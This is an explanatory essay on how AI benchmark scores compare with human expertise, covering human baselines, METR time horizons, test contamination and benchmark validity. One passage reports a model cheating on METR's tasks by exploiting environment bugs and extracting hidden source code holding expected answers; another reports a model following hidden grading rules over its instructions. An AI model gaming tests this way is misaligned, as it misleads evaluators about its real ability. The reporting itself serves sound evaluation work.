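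Pay affects how hard people try, and time limits affect how far they get. Participants who are paid the same for a guess as for an hour's thought may well guess, and a time limit that is generous for a model can stop a person halfway through a task.

The way testers combine people's results can also tilt the comparison. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, had about 40 outstanding mathematics undergraduates and subject experts work in teams on problems from its FrontierMath benchmark. They had four and a half hours and internet access. The human score of 35% counts every problem that at least one team solved. The fair counterpart for a model would be its best result over several attempts, not its average. (OpenAI's GDPval takes another route and has professionals compare finished pieces of work by people and models.)

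### Two exams

GPQA, short for "Google-proof question and answer", has a measured specialist baseline. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarises its design. Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote 448 questions with four options each, so guessing yields 25%. People who held or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting mistakes they recognised in retrospect. Highly skilled people from outside the field got 34%, despite having unrestricted web access and spending more than half an hour per question on average. The baseline is useful because the gap between the two groups shows that the questions require knowledge a clever outsider can't quickly look up.

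Developers usually report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that specialists tended to get right and most non-specialists got wrong. Selecting questions this way distorts the human scores. In the Policy Lab's list of baselines, the non-specialists score 21.9% on Diamond, which is worse than guessing, because the subset consists largely of questions they had failed. The selection also raises the specialists' score, which is 81.2%. OpenAI later recruited other PhD-level experts, who scored 69.7%. This is the fairer figure because their answers had played no part in the selection.

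OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 39% on Diamond around the time the benchmark appeared. In November 2025 Google reported 91.9% for Gemini 3 Pro, so models had passed the specialists by a wide margin more than a year ago. AI systems have therefore reached expert level on this exam if "expert" is judged by test accuracy, the least demanding of the four readings. The comparison slightly favored the specialists, since each answered questions only in their own field while one model had to cover all three.

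*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced a harder test because models were already scoring above 90% on older ones. Subject experts contributed 2,500 questions in dozens of fields, from mathematics to the humanities. The organisers admitted a question only if the leading models of the time had failed it, so low initial scores were guaranteed and are not evidence of how people would do. The test has no human baseline comparable to GPQA's. A fair one would need the right specialist for every question, because nobody has mastered dozens of fields. Google reported in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.5% without tools, but it is unknown whether those specialists would have scored higher or lower.

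Admitting only questions that the models failed also raised the share with wrong official answers, and better models would raise it more. Suppose that 5% of the submitted questions have a wrong official answer, and that the models can solve 80% of the sound ones. They fail 20% of the sound questions but practically all of the faulty ones, because a correct answer doesn't match the key. The faulty share of the admitted questions is then 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2), or about 21%. If the models solve 90% of the sound questions, the share rises to 34%.

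FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific literature research, used its own agent and independent experts to audit the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*). The exam's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Scale AI, which helped create the exam, then ran its own checks and put the error rate at 18%.

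Even at the lower figure, with 18% of the answers in a set wrong, a chemist who knew all the right ones would score about 82%. A model that scored 95% on the same set would have to be reproducing some of the errors, so its high score would be a reason for suspicion.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, measures models in units of human working time. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced its measure, the time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human time, at which a model succeeds with a stated probability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

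1. METR assembles self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can grade.
2. It hires professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. Where no reliable times exist, METR uses estimates.
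3. It runs the model on each task six times.
4. It fits an S-shaped logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length.
5. It reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%, or 80%.

The curve is P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how steeply success declines as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability of success is one half.

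A five-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people. The horizon also does not show that the model equals a professional on five-hour tasks. The people who were timed started each task without knowing the code or the project, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. They also failed some tasks, and METR leaves those attempts out when it calculates task lengths. Determining whether a model is better than people at five-hour tasks would require comparing their success rates.

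A model's horizon can depend heavily on the chosen probability of success. In late 2025, METR measured Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on the suite of tasks it used then and found a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes), but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. These two points determine the curve. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, and according to the formula the odds equal (*h*/*t*)^*b*. So 4 = (289/27)^*b*, which gives *b* = ln 4 / ln 10.7 ≈ 0.585. Every time the length of a task doubles, the odds of success are multiplied by 2^−0.585 ≈ 0.67, which means they fall by about a third.

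The same formula gives a horizon for any other probability. For 95%, the odds are 19 to 1, so *t* = 289 / 19^(1/0.585), or just under two minutes.

| Chance of success | Length of task for a person | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 289 minutes | METR's fitted curve |
| 80% | 27 minutes | METR's fitted curve |
| 95% | about 1.9 minutes | extrapolation |
| 99% | about 7 seconds | extrapolation |

The last two rows are not very reliable. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. If faults make 2% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect agent can't reach 99%.

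The shape of the curve is also doubtful in the region where the extrapolation takes place. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks of 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks of 30 minutes, while difficulty rose almost linearly elsewhere. If success rates hardly change across that range, a small difference in the measured rate can move an 80% horizon from 27 minutes to something much shorter or longer. It is therefore safe to conclude that Claude Opus 4.5 was far from dependable on tasks that take people hours, but not that it was dependable only on two-minute tasks.

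### How fast the horizon grows

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) published a new version of the measure in January, with 228 tasks instead of 170. On the new suite, the doubling time was 131 days when measured from the start of 2023 and 89 days when measured from the start of 2024. The choice of period makes a large difference, because a horizon that doubles every seven months grows less than fourfold in a year, while one that doubles every 89 days grows seventeenfold.

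The choice of tasks matters as well. On the old suite the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, not 89. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes when METR changed the suite, although the model itself was the same, and Claude Opus 4.5's rose from 289 to 320. (METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026 that had affected its measurements, so these values are not final either.)

Fithian's result also casts some doubt on the trend. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models made the easier jump between March 2023, when GPT-4 reached about 4 minutes, and December 2024, when OpenAI's o1 reached about 40. Some of the growth in that period may therefore reflect how the scale measures progress more than improvement in the models.

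The trend is less sensitive to errors in the human times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, published in November 2026 by a pseudonymous analyst (ErnestScribbler, 2026), recalculated it to allow for failed human attempts and for tasks that few or no people had completed. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, since a person who gives up after six hours shows that the task can take longer than that. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. An error that affects all tasks equally shifts every model's horizon by the same factor, so the growth rate would change only if the error grew with the length of the task, which ErnestScribbler could not rule out. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, the long tasks would look shorter than they are.

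### Above 16 hours

Estimating a model's horizon requires some tasks that the model can't do, as well as some that it can, and by early 2026 METR was running out of tasks that were too hard. It estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote David Rein, a METR researcher who also led the work on GPQA.

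In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that should take them eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. A 16-hour horizon is therefore based largely on estimates of how long a professional would need.

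METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release but considers none of its estimates of the model's time horizon reliable, because the model cheated. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had run in the same harness. It defines cheating as any attempt to score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimates ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on whether testers counted such runs as failures, left them out or counted them as successes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

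The strictest count, which treats cheating as failure, gives the lowest of these figures. It is the best one to use for a claim about expertise, because a professional who cheated on an exam would fail it. It may still understate the model's ability, since a run that ended in cheating doesn't show whether the model could have solved the task honestly.

On 20 November METR published a new assessment, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The updated tests include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relates from a report in *MIT Technology Review*. Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but models did worse where success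 took judgement. Asked to design new evaluations for AI systems, they did not produce a single one that METR's staff considered useful. They also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Here METR's own researchers acted as the expert judges, which makes the result less objective than an automatic grade but closer to how the field assesses such work. (The UK AI Security Institute applies the idea of a time horizon to attacks on computer systems.)

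### One success in ten, or ten in ten

A 50% horizon sounds like a coin toss on every attempt, but METR's data show a different pattern. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. Suppose it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks. For a task picked at random, the chances over ten attempts compare with those of a coin toss as follows:

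| | At least one success in ten | Ten successes in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Every attempt is a coin toss | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Pattern like GPT-5's | 67% | 33% |

Both rows describe a model with an average success rate of 50%. In the second, retrying helps much less, but consistent success is hundreds of times more common. If an employer can identify the third of tasks that this model does reliably, the model is useful for those tasks. Otherwise, the employer has to check everything. An average score doesn't show this difference, so a report on an agent's reliability should also give the share of tasks on which it succeeded every time.

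Reliability on a given kind of task improves as horizons grow, but slowly at the upper end. Claude Opus 4.5's curve puts its success rate on 27-minute tasks at 80%. A successor with ten times the horizon and the same slope would succeed on about 94% of them. Reaching 99% would take a horizon roughly 240 times as long, or about eight doublings, which would take more than two and a half years at four months per doubling. The shape of the curve is doubtful, so this calculation only illustrates why AI systems could usually succeed at a kind of task years before they almost always do.

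AI companies' own figures suggest that models are much less reliable on real work than on METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam, draws on success rates that OpenAI and Google published in 2026 for tasks their staff had given to AI. By his analysis, models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous requests, unsolvable tasks and faulty tools. METR's chart puts the task length for the same success rate at about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, and extrapolating the chart to newer models gives lengths 33 and 41 times the companies' figures.

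Part of this gap arises because METR and the companies base task times on different people. METR times people who are new to the task, and Naam mentions estimates that a specialist in the area may be up to ten times faster. A task that takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes might therefore take METR's contractors more than two hours. Even a tenfold correction leaves a factor of three or four, which could be because real tasks are messier than METR's or because the extrapolations go beyond anything METR has measured. The companies' times are more relevant to whether a system can replace an experienced colleague.

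### Placing people on a scale made for models

Comparing people and models one test at a time produces a patchwork. The Policy Lab has tried to put them all on one scale, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, with which Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score. The method, from a paper by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, gives every model a capability and every benchmark a difficulty. It then adjusts these numbers until the differences between them fit the observed scores as well as possible. This makes it possible to compare two models that never took the same test. The Policy Lab added groups of people to the data as if they were models:

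| Group or model | Estimated capability |
|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.54 |
| GPT-5 | 2.81 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 |
| Top performer | 4.53 |

On this evidence, models passed the domain expert in 2025. If the trend stays linear, they will reach the top performer around October 2027, with a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028.

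The Policy Lab got a sensible-looking ranking only after leaving out 8 of the 38 benchmarks, mainly tests of common sense, which are easy for people and have been hard for models. With all 38 included, the average human ranked above the domain expert. The method assumes that a single ability explains success on every test. This works fairly well for people, since someone who can solve a doctoral chemistry problem can nearly always answer an everyday question about time or space, but models often solve the first and fail the second. A single scale therefore can't represent both people and models, even if the tests that show the difference are left out.

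Most of the human groups also have only two to four results each. The domain expert's position depends on two scores on GPQA Diamond and one score that the creators of an older exam, MMLU, estimated rather than measured. The top performer combines the Olympiad medallist with the best player of a geography game. One of the committee's two scores, from a finance benchmark, measures how often experts agreed with one another, not how often they were right. None of the human scores in the main analysis comes from a test of programming or computer security.

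The Policy Lab warns that reaching the "domain expert" level doesn't mean a model can replace such experts at work, and it plans to collect more data and use several scales. For now, its result adds little to what GPQA already showed, which is that models answer difficult closed questions in science more accurately than specialists who have sat the same exam. The 2027 date has even weaker support, because it depends on when the trend line reaches a human score based largely on two people's results.

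## Could the systems have seen the answers before the test?

Models outscore specialists on GPQA, but their scores show skill only if they worked out the answers. Contamination occurs when a model is exposed to test items or their answers, in training or during the test. It is hard to avoid because most benchmarks are public. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) explains that once the tasks, reference solutions and discussions of them are online, they can enter training data, search tools and the examples developers use to tune a model.

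### Five ways to get the answers

In the simplest case, the training data contains an exact copy of the test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) examines base models, which developers have trained to predict text but not yet turned into assistants. The researchers gave Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base a problem from HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and let it keep writing after it had answered. It then wrote out the next four problems in order, with their reference solutions and a typo from the original ("examble"). Across all runs, it reproduced 96% of HumanEval and 35% of the main GPQA set. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and none of GPQA.

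Training data can also contain a test item in other words. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the AI model Olmo 3 for "semantic duplicates", texts from which a model could learn everything it needs to solve a test item. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one, and so did 76% of the problems from the contest site CodeForces. The CodeForces figure is more worrying, because any large collection of code is bound to contain exercises as basic as MBPP's. The search also found that Olmo's training data accidentally included at least 49.5% of a logic benchmark on which its developers reported results. The developers have since fixed this.

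Public discussion can reveal a solution without reproducing the test. A fix to a popular program appears in release notes, forum threads and later versions of the code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task from Django, a toolkit for building websites, whose hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`. The task description did not explicitly ask for this parameter, but GPT-5.2's written reasoning included it, along with a note that it was probably introduced around Django 4.1.

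A developer can also train a model on tasks that closely resemble the test without using any test item. This is not always illegitimate, since students practise on past papers and often learn the subject by doing so. What matters is whether the improvement carries over to anything except the exam. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on half of MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles. Its accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on that half and by just as much on the other half, but not on a related benchmark. They call this "shallow generalization". (The related benchmark is a weak control, because Olmo's score on it was close to guessing.)

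Finally, an agent with web access can look up the answer during the test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied such agents on six medical benchmarks. On one of the older benchmarks, an agent found pages containing the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. The researchers estimate that leaks of this kind raised scores by up to 4%. The effect is presumably this small because the agent would have answered many of those questions correctly anyway.

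Testers can fairly easily keep a model from finding the answers during the test. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page on how the institute runs that coding benchmark, describes two precautions. The model has no network access, and the testers delete the project's later history from the model's copy of the code because that history contains the human fix.

### What each detection method misses

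Developers usually search their training data for text that overlaps with the test and delete the matches. For GPT-4, OpenAI looked for shared strings of 50 characters. Such filters find copies but hardly any paraphrases. Spiesberger and colleagues ran several published filters on the duplicates they had confirmed. The best one removed 6.5% of them, and all the filters together removed 11% of the CodeForces duplicates and under 1% of the MBPP ones. For most models, outsiders cannot run this search because the developers keep the data secret.

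Benchmark creators can put a marker string, or "canary", in their files. This unique text lets developers recognise the files and leave them out of training data, and lets others detect that a training collection included them. But someone who copies a question to a forum may not copy the marker, and the material used to build the test never had one. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026) based its tasks on real code changes and known security flaws, with instructions rewritten so that nobody could find them by searching. The paper concedes that a model may still have seen the original code or a public analysis of the flaw.

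A tester can hide one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question and ask the model to supply it. A correct reply suggests the model has seen the question, because working out the right answer doesn't reveal how the examiner worded a wrong one. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) applies this test to six models and 513 questions from MMLU, an older exam covering many subjects. But some wrong options can be guessed. If the visible ones are 2, 4 and 8, the hidden one may well be 16. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a few correct guesses even on newly generated questions. The test also misses a model that learned the question and the right answer from a discussion that left out the other options.

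Other tests use the probabilities that a model assigns to text. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) compares some of these tests, including one that averages the probabilities of the least likely tokens in an item. In theory, a model should assign higher probabilities to even the unusual words of a text it has seen before. But the probabilities may also be high because the text is conventional.

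Testers can check whether a system has seen the answers by rewriting the test items, without looking inside the model or its training data. If the score falls when the wording or names change but the task does not, familiarity with the original version was helping. The tester has to make sure the rewritten items are not harder. Rewriting can't remove the advantage of having already learned the idea behind the solution.

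A model cannot have trained on problems published after its training data ends. LiveCodeBench therefore collects new contest problems, and *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that a DeepSeek model and GPT-4o scored lower on problems released after their training data ended. But new problems may be harder than old ones or closely resemble them, and they may end up in the training data of later models. The last public set of LiveCodeBench Pro, the successor to LiveCodeBench, covers July to September 2025, so 2026 models may have trained on it.

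A held-out set, which the creators keep private, protects well against copying but less well against shallow generalization. If the creators publish half of a benchmark and keep the other half private, a developer who trains on the public half may raise the score on both, as happened with MuSR. Outsiders also have to trust whoever holds the items, since they can't check the answers for mistakes.

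Landgrebe and Smith cite a review of 55 studies which concluded that no method of detecting contamination is consistently reliable. They infer that researchers can rarely rule it out. That is correct, but researchers can at least estimate how much difference contamination makes.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

The best-documented case involves SWE-bench, which was then the standard test of coding agents. It dates from 2023 and consists of 2,294 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem is based on an issue, usually a bug report, that the project's maintainers had already resolved through a pull request on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model gets the text of the issue and the code as it was before the fix, and has to change the code. A program then runs tests that the model has not seen, including some that failed before the human fix and some that already passed.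 The model solves the problem only if every test passes.

Many of the descriptions were vague, and some tests rejected correct fixes, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three checking each one. In August 2024 it published the 500 best as SWE-bench Verified. Scores rose quickly at first, but in the six months before February 2026 the best result only went from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures.

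It examined 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team rechecked the flaws they reported. They found material flaws in 59.4% of the problems:

- 35.5% had tests that were too narrow and insisted on details the description never mentioned. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, so any fix that gave the function another name failed.
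- 18.8% had tests that were too wide. One problem came from a pull request that fixed three bugs, and the tests checked all three, but the description mentioned only one.
- 5.1% had other flaws.

The 59.4% figure applies only to the problems OpenAI chose, not to the whole benchmark. OpenAI chose problems that models often failed, which concentrates the broken ones, as the same kind of selection did in Humanity's Last Exam. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* calculates that about 82 problems are flawed, or 16.4% of the full 500. If those 82 can't be solved without inside information, a model without it could score at most about 83.6%. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which are worth 6.2 percentage points on the full set.

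This was one of the signs that made OpenAI suspect contamination. To look for more, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every problem. GPT-5 had 15 turns to draw out what the models had memorised and could change its approach as it went. Because GPT-5 had the reference solution, OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5 had not revealed too much.

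For some problems, all three models could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the task. GPT-5.2 produced the essential code change from a one-line hint. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the original code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash gave details of the task description and the exact code change from just the task's ID. OpenAI did not publish how often this happened. The examples show that models from three developers had been exposed to parts of the test, but not how much this raised their scores.

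OpenAI concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflected models' prior exposure to the benchmark. It stopped reporting the score and urged other developers to do the same. It recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July after estimating that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken. Bad tests lower a score and leaked answers raise it, so 80% on SWE-bench Verified could understate or overstate a model's skill.

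### How much memory adds to a score

Suppose a model solves a share *m* of the items from memory and gets a share *q* of the remaining ones right. Its observed score is then

*s* = *m* + (1 − *m*)*q*, which gives *q* = (*s* − *m*) / (1 − *m*).

With a score of 80% and *m* = 0.30, *q* is 0.50 / 0.70, or about 71%. Even when nearly a third of the test has leaked, the score is only about nine points too high, because a model this good would have solved most of the leaked items anyway.

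This estimate assumes that the leaked items are as hard for the model as the others. The model's clean score would be 50% if it could have solved none of the leaked items unaided, and 80% if it could have solved them all, in which case the leak made no difference.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* makes the most pessimistic of these assumptions and marks every leaked item wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks then falls from 85.2% to 68.6%, which takes it from first to last among the four models tested. On HumanEval, its score falls from 100% to 3.7% because it had recited 158 of the 164 problems. It solved all six of the others, so the 3.7% does not measure how many such problems it can solve. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, it solved roughly 86% of those it had not recited and 92% of those it had. Either ERNIE can do these problems or it had memorised more of them than the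 researchers detected, and its results on the old items cannot show which.

The formula also shows how much contamination it would take to overturn a claim. Gemini 3 Pro scored 91.9% on GPQA Diamond, while the specialists OpenAI recruited scored 69.7%. For *q* to equal the specialists' score, *m* would have to be 0.73, meaning that the model answered almost three quarters of the questions from memory. ERNIE recited 35% of the larger set from which Diamond comes. A model may well have memorised answers that it does not recite, but a moderate leak would not explain so large a lead over the specialists.

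### Old items against new ones

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, measured the effect by disguising SWE-bench Verified. They reworded the issues, renamed files and functions, changed the order of the code, and rewrote the parts near the bug without changing what they did. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. All four models did worse:

| Model | Original tasks | Disguised tasks | Implied share solved from memory |
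|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 13% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 18% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 25% |

The last column uses the formula above, with the score on the disguised tasks as *q*. Gemini's share is probably too high for the benchmark as a whole, because the researchers tested Gemini only on the 300 tasks with the clearest signs of leakage.

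They had found those signs by revealing each issue to the models piece by piece, without giving them access to the code. Each model produced details it had not been given for more than 65% of the tasks, and reproduced parts of the actual fix or the tests for more than 18%. The 18% figure is better evidence of contamination, because the 65% figure includes cases where a model only named the right file, which a programmer who knows Django well could often do too.

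The disguise therefore kept the agents from using some legitimate knowledge. Renaming caused most of the drop in performance, and an employer would pay extra for someone who already knows the names in a large project. In one example, an agent needed 37 steps to fix a Django bug under the familiar names and 217 to reach the same fix under the new ones.

The disguise may also make tasks harder by introducing confusing names, such as `LedgerSuite` for a set of database queries. To test this, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) with the disguise and the same number without it. This suggests that the disguise does not make tasks harder, but the sample is small. The model lost about a quarter of its successes on SWE-bench Verified, and a loss of that size here would have been only four or five tasks.

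Changing what a task requires has a larger effect. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated an experiment by Lo and Lo, who had altered the requirements or the starting code of 89 tasks from the coding benchmark DeepSWE. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and the score of Kimi-K3.1-Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The altered tasks may be somewhat harder in themselves.

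The evidence of exposure is more direct for Kimi. Schaeffer and Räuker found that on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of work in a command-line terminal, Kimi K3.1 stated hidden grading rules as if they were part of its instructions in 23% of its attempts, while its predecessor never did. When they edited a task to contradict such a rule, the model kept following the old rule. A good guess about how the grader works could explain why the model stated hidden rules, but is unlikely to explain why it followed a rule that the task contradicted.

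Paraphrased test items can also raise scores when they make up a realistic share of the training data. Spiesberger and colleagues estimate that about four training items in 10,000 are semantic duplicates of a benchmark's items. When they trained small models on data with that proportion of duplicates, scores rose by 10 to 11 points on MuSR items that had no duplicate in the data, though the effect varied between benchmarks.

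Scores drop by 6 to 16 points on rewritten tasks. Drops of that size could easily change the order of models on a leaderboard or turn a narrow win over a human baseline into a loss. They are too small to attribute coding ability to memorized answers alone, since DeepSeek-v4-Flash still solved two thirds of the disguised tasks.

### Problems that nobody had solved

Defenders of the systems point to their proofs of open mathematical problems and their discovery of security flaws that nobody had reported. The systems could not have memorised these answers, provided that the problems really were unsolved.

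In mathematics, a problem listed as "open" may already have a published solution. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website of problems posed by Paul Erdős, where "open" means in practice that nobody has told the site of a solution. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) lists ten problems for which GPT-5 found published solutions that the site had missed. This was useful, but it was a literature search. Early in 2026, AI was credited with solving Problem 397, which turned out to be a question from the 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026).

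In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026), Feng and 23 co-authors classified 13 of the 700 problems listed as open on the Erdős problems site as addressed. Five of the solutions seemed to be new, and the other eight problems already had solutions in the literature. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) cautions against reading 13 in 700 as a success rate, because the 13 include solutions found in the literature as well as proofs, and nobody had confirmed that all 700 problems were open.

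The evidence that AI systems produced a new solution is stronger for Problem 728, which they solved in January 2026. A forum member with a good record of finding earlier solutions looked for one and found none. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) acknowledges that nobody can prove that no earlier solution exists.

A solution can be new without containing a new idea. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) cites the mathematician Terence Tao, who treats contamination as a matter of degree. At one end, the complete solution is in the literature and the model reproduces it. Towards the other, the model combines known results and techniques, which can be legitimate research. Bloom thinks that many of the Erdős problems solved by AI were obscure and needed only straightforward changes to well-known methods. He makes an exception for a few famous ones, such as the unit distance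 conjecture, on which mathematicians had already published many papers. Like the objection that LLMs only interpolate, this counts against the systems' originality but not their competence.

The argument is at least as good for security. The flaws in Firefox and the Linux kernel that OpenAI describes as previously unknown could not have had public write-ups for the models to learn from. Even if someone had found one earlier and kept it secret, it would not have been in the training data. Such reports also come from outside the AI companies. Michels and colleagues report that Daniel Stenberg, who created the data-transfer program curl, credits AI analysis in skilled hands with finding deep vulnerabilities that earlier tools had missed. The models have probably trained on descriptions of hundreds of similar flaws, but human security researchers learn from such descriptions too.

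These successes support the claim that some AI systems can do some expert-level work without having seen the answer, but they don't validate any particular benchmark score. A model that can prove a new theorem could still have gained ten points on a coding benchmark from leaked solutions, and a discovery by one company's model is no evidence about another company's model.

They also leave it unclear how often the systems succeed. "Successes are announced and failures are not," as Tao puts it, so the public record seldom shows how many problems a system tried. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore fixed a list of 68 difficult open problems in advance and tested five AI systems on it, with a budget of up to $300 per attempt. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, and the other four scored 0%.

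## Do benchmark tasks and graders capture professional work?

A model can do well on problems it has never seen and still be poor at the job they come from, because the problems may cover too little of the work or the grader may misjudge the results. Either flaw would reduce the benchmark's construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for qualities that nobody can measure directly, such as personality. Skill in software engineering can't be measured directly either, so testers have to infer it from the number of tasks a model solves.

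### Four kinds of validity

Researchers divide construct validity into several kinds, and SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark from Scale AI, can illustrate four of them. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, the benchmark's creators searched the histories of 41 software projects for changes that fixed a bug or added a feature and came with new tests. Experts then wrote a problem statement and a list of requirements for each change. As with SWE-bench Verified, a model resolves a task only if its code passes every test, old and new.

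*Content validity* is the degree to which the tasks cover every important part of the ability. SWE-bench Pro covers changing existing code to match a written description, but not finding out what a customer wants, designing a new system or reviewing a colleague's code. Coding tests as a group also cover programming languages unevenly. In *BenchBrowser*, Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) built a search tool for more than 20 collections of benchmarks and found far fewer items on programming in Go than in Python. A company that works in Go therefore has much less evidence to rely on.

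*Convergent validity* means that tests of the same ability rank systems in roughly the same order. On SWE-bench Pro's public tasks, GPT-5 scored 23.1% and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7%. On 276 private tasks taken from start-ups' own code, Claude Opus 4.1 led with 17.8% against 14.9%. That lead is about eight tasks and may be due to chance. But if the order kept changing from one set of tasks to the next, the scores would not show which model was the better programmer.

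*Discriminant validity* requires a test's scores to agree less closely with tests of other abilities than with tests of the same ability. If SWE-bench Pro ranked models exactly as a biology exam did, its scores might reflect only general ability and nothing specific to programming.

*Predictive validity* is how well scores forecast later results. SWE-bench Pro would have it if maintainers later accepted more pull requests from the models with higher scores. Customers care most about this kind of validity, and no benchmark can establish it alone, because the later results have to come from outside the test.

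### What the tests cover

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how benchmark creators deal with these questions. They began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, which an AI model screened for relevance. A team of 29 experts then chose the final 445 and answered a fixed list of questions about each.

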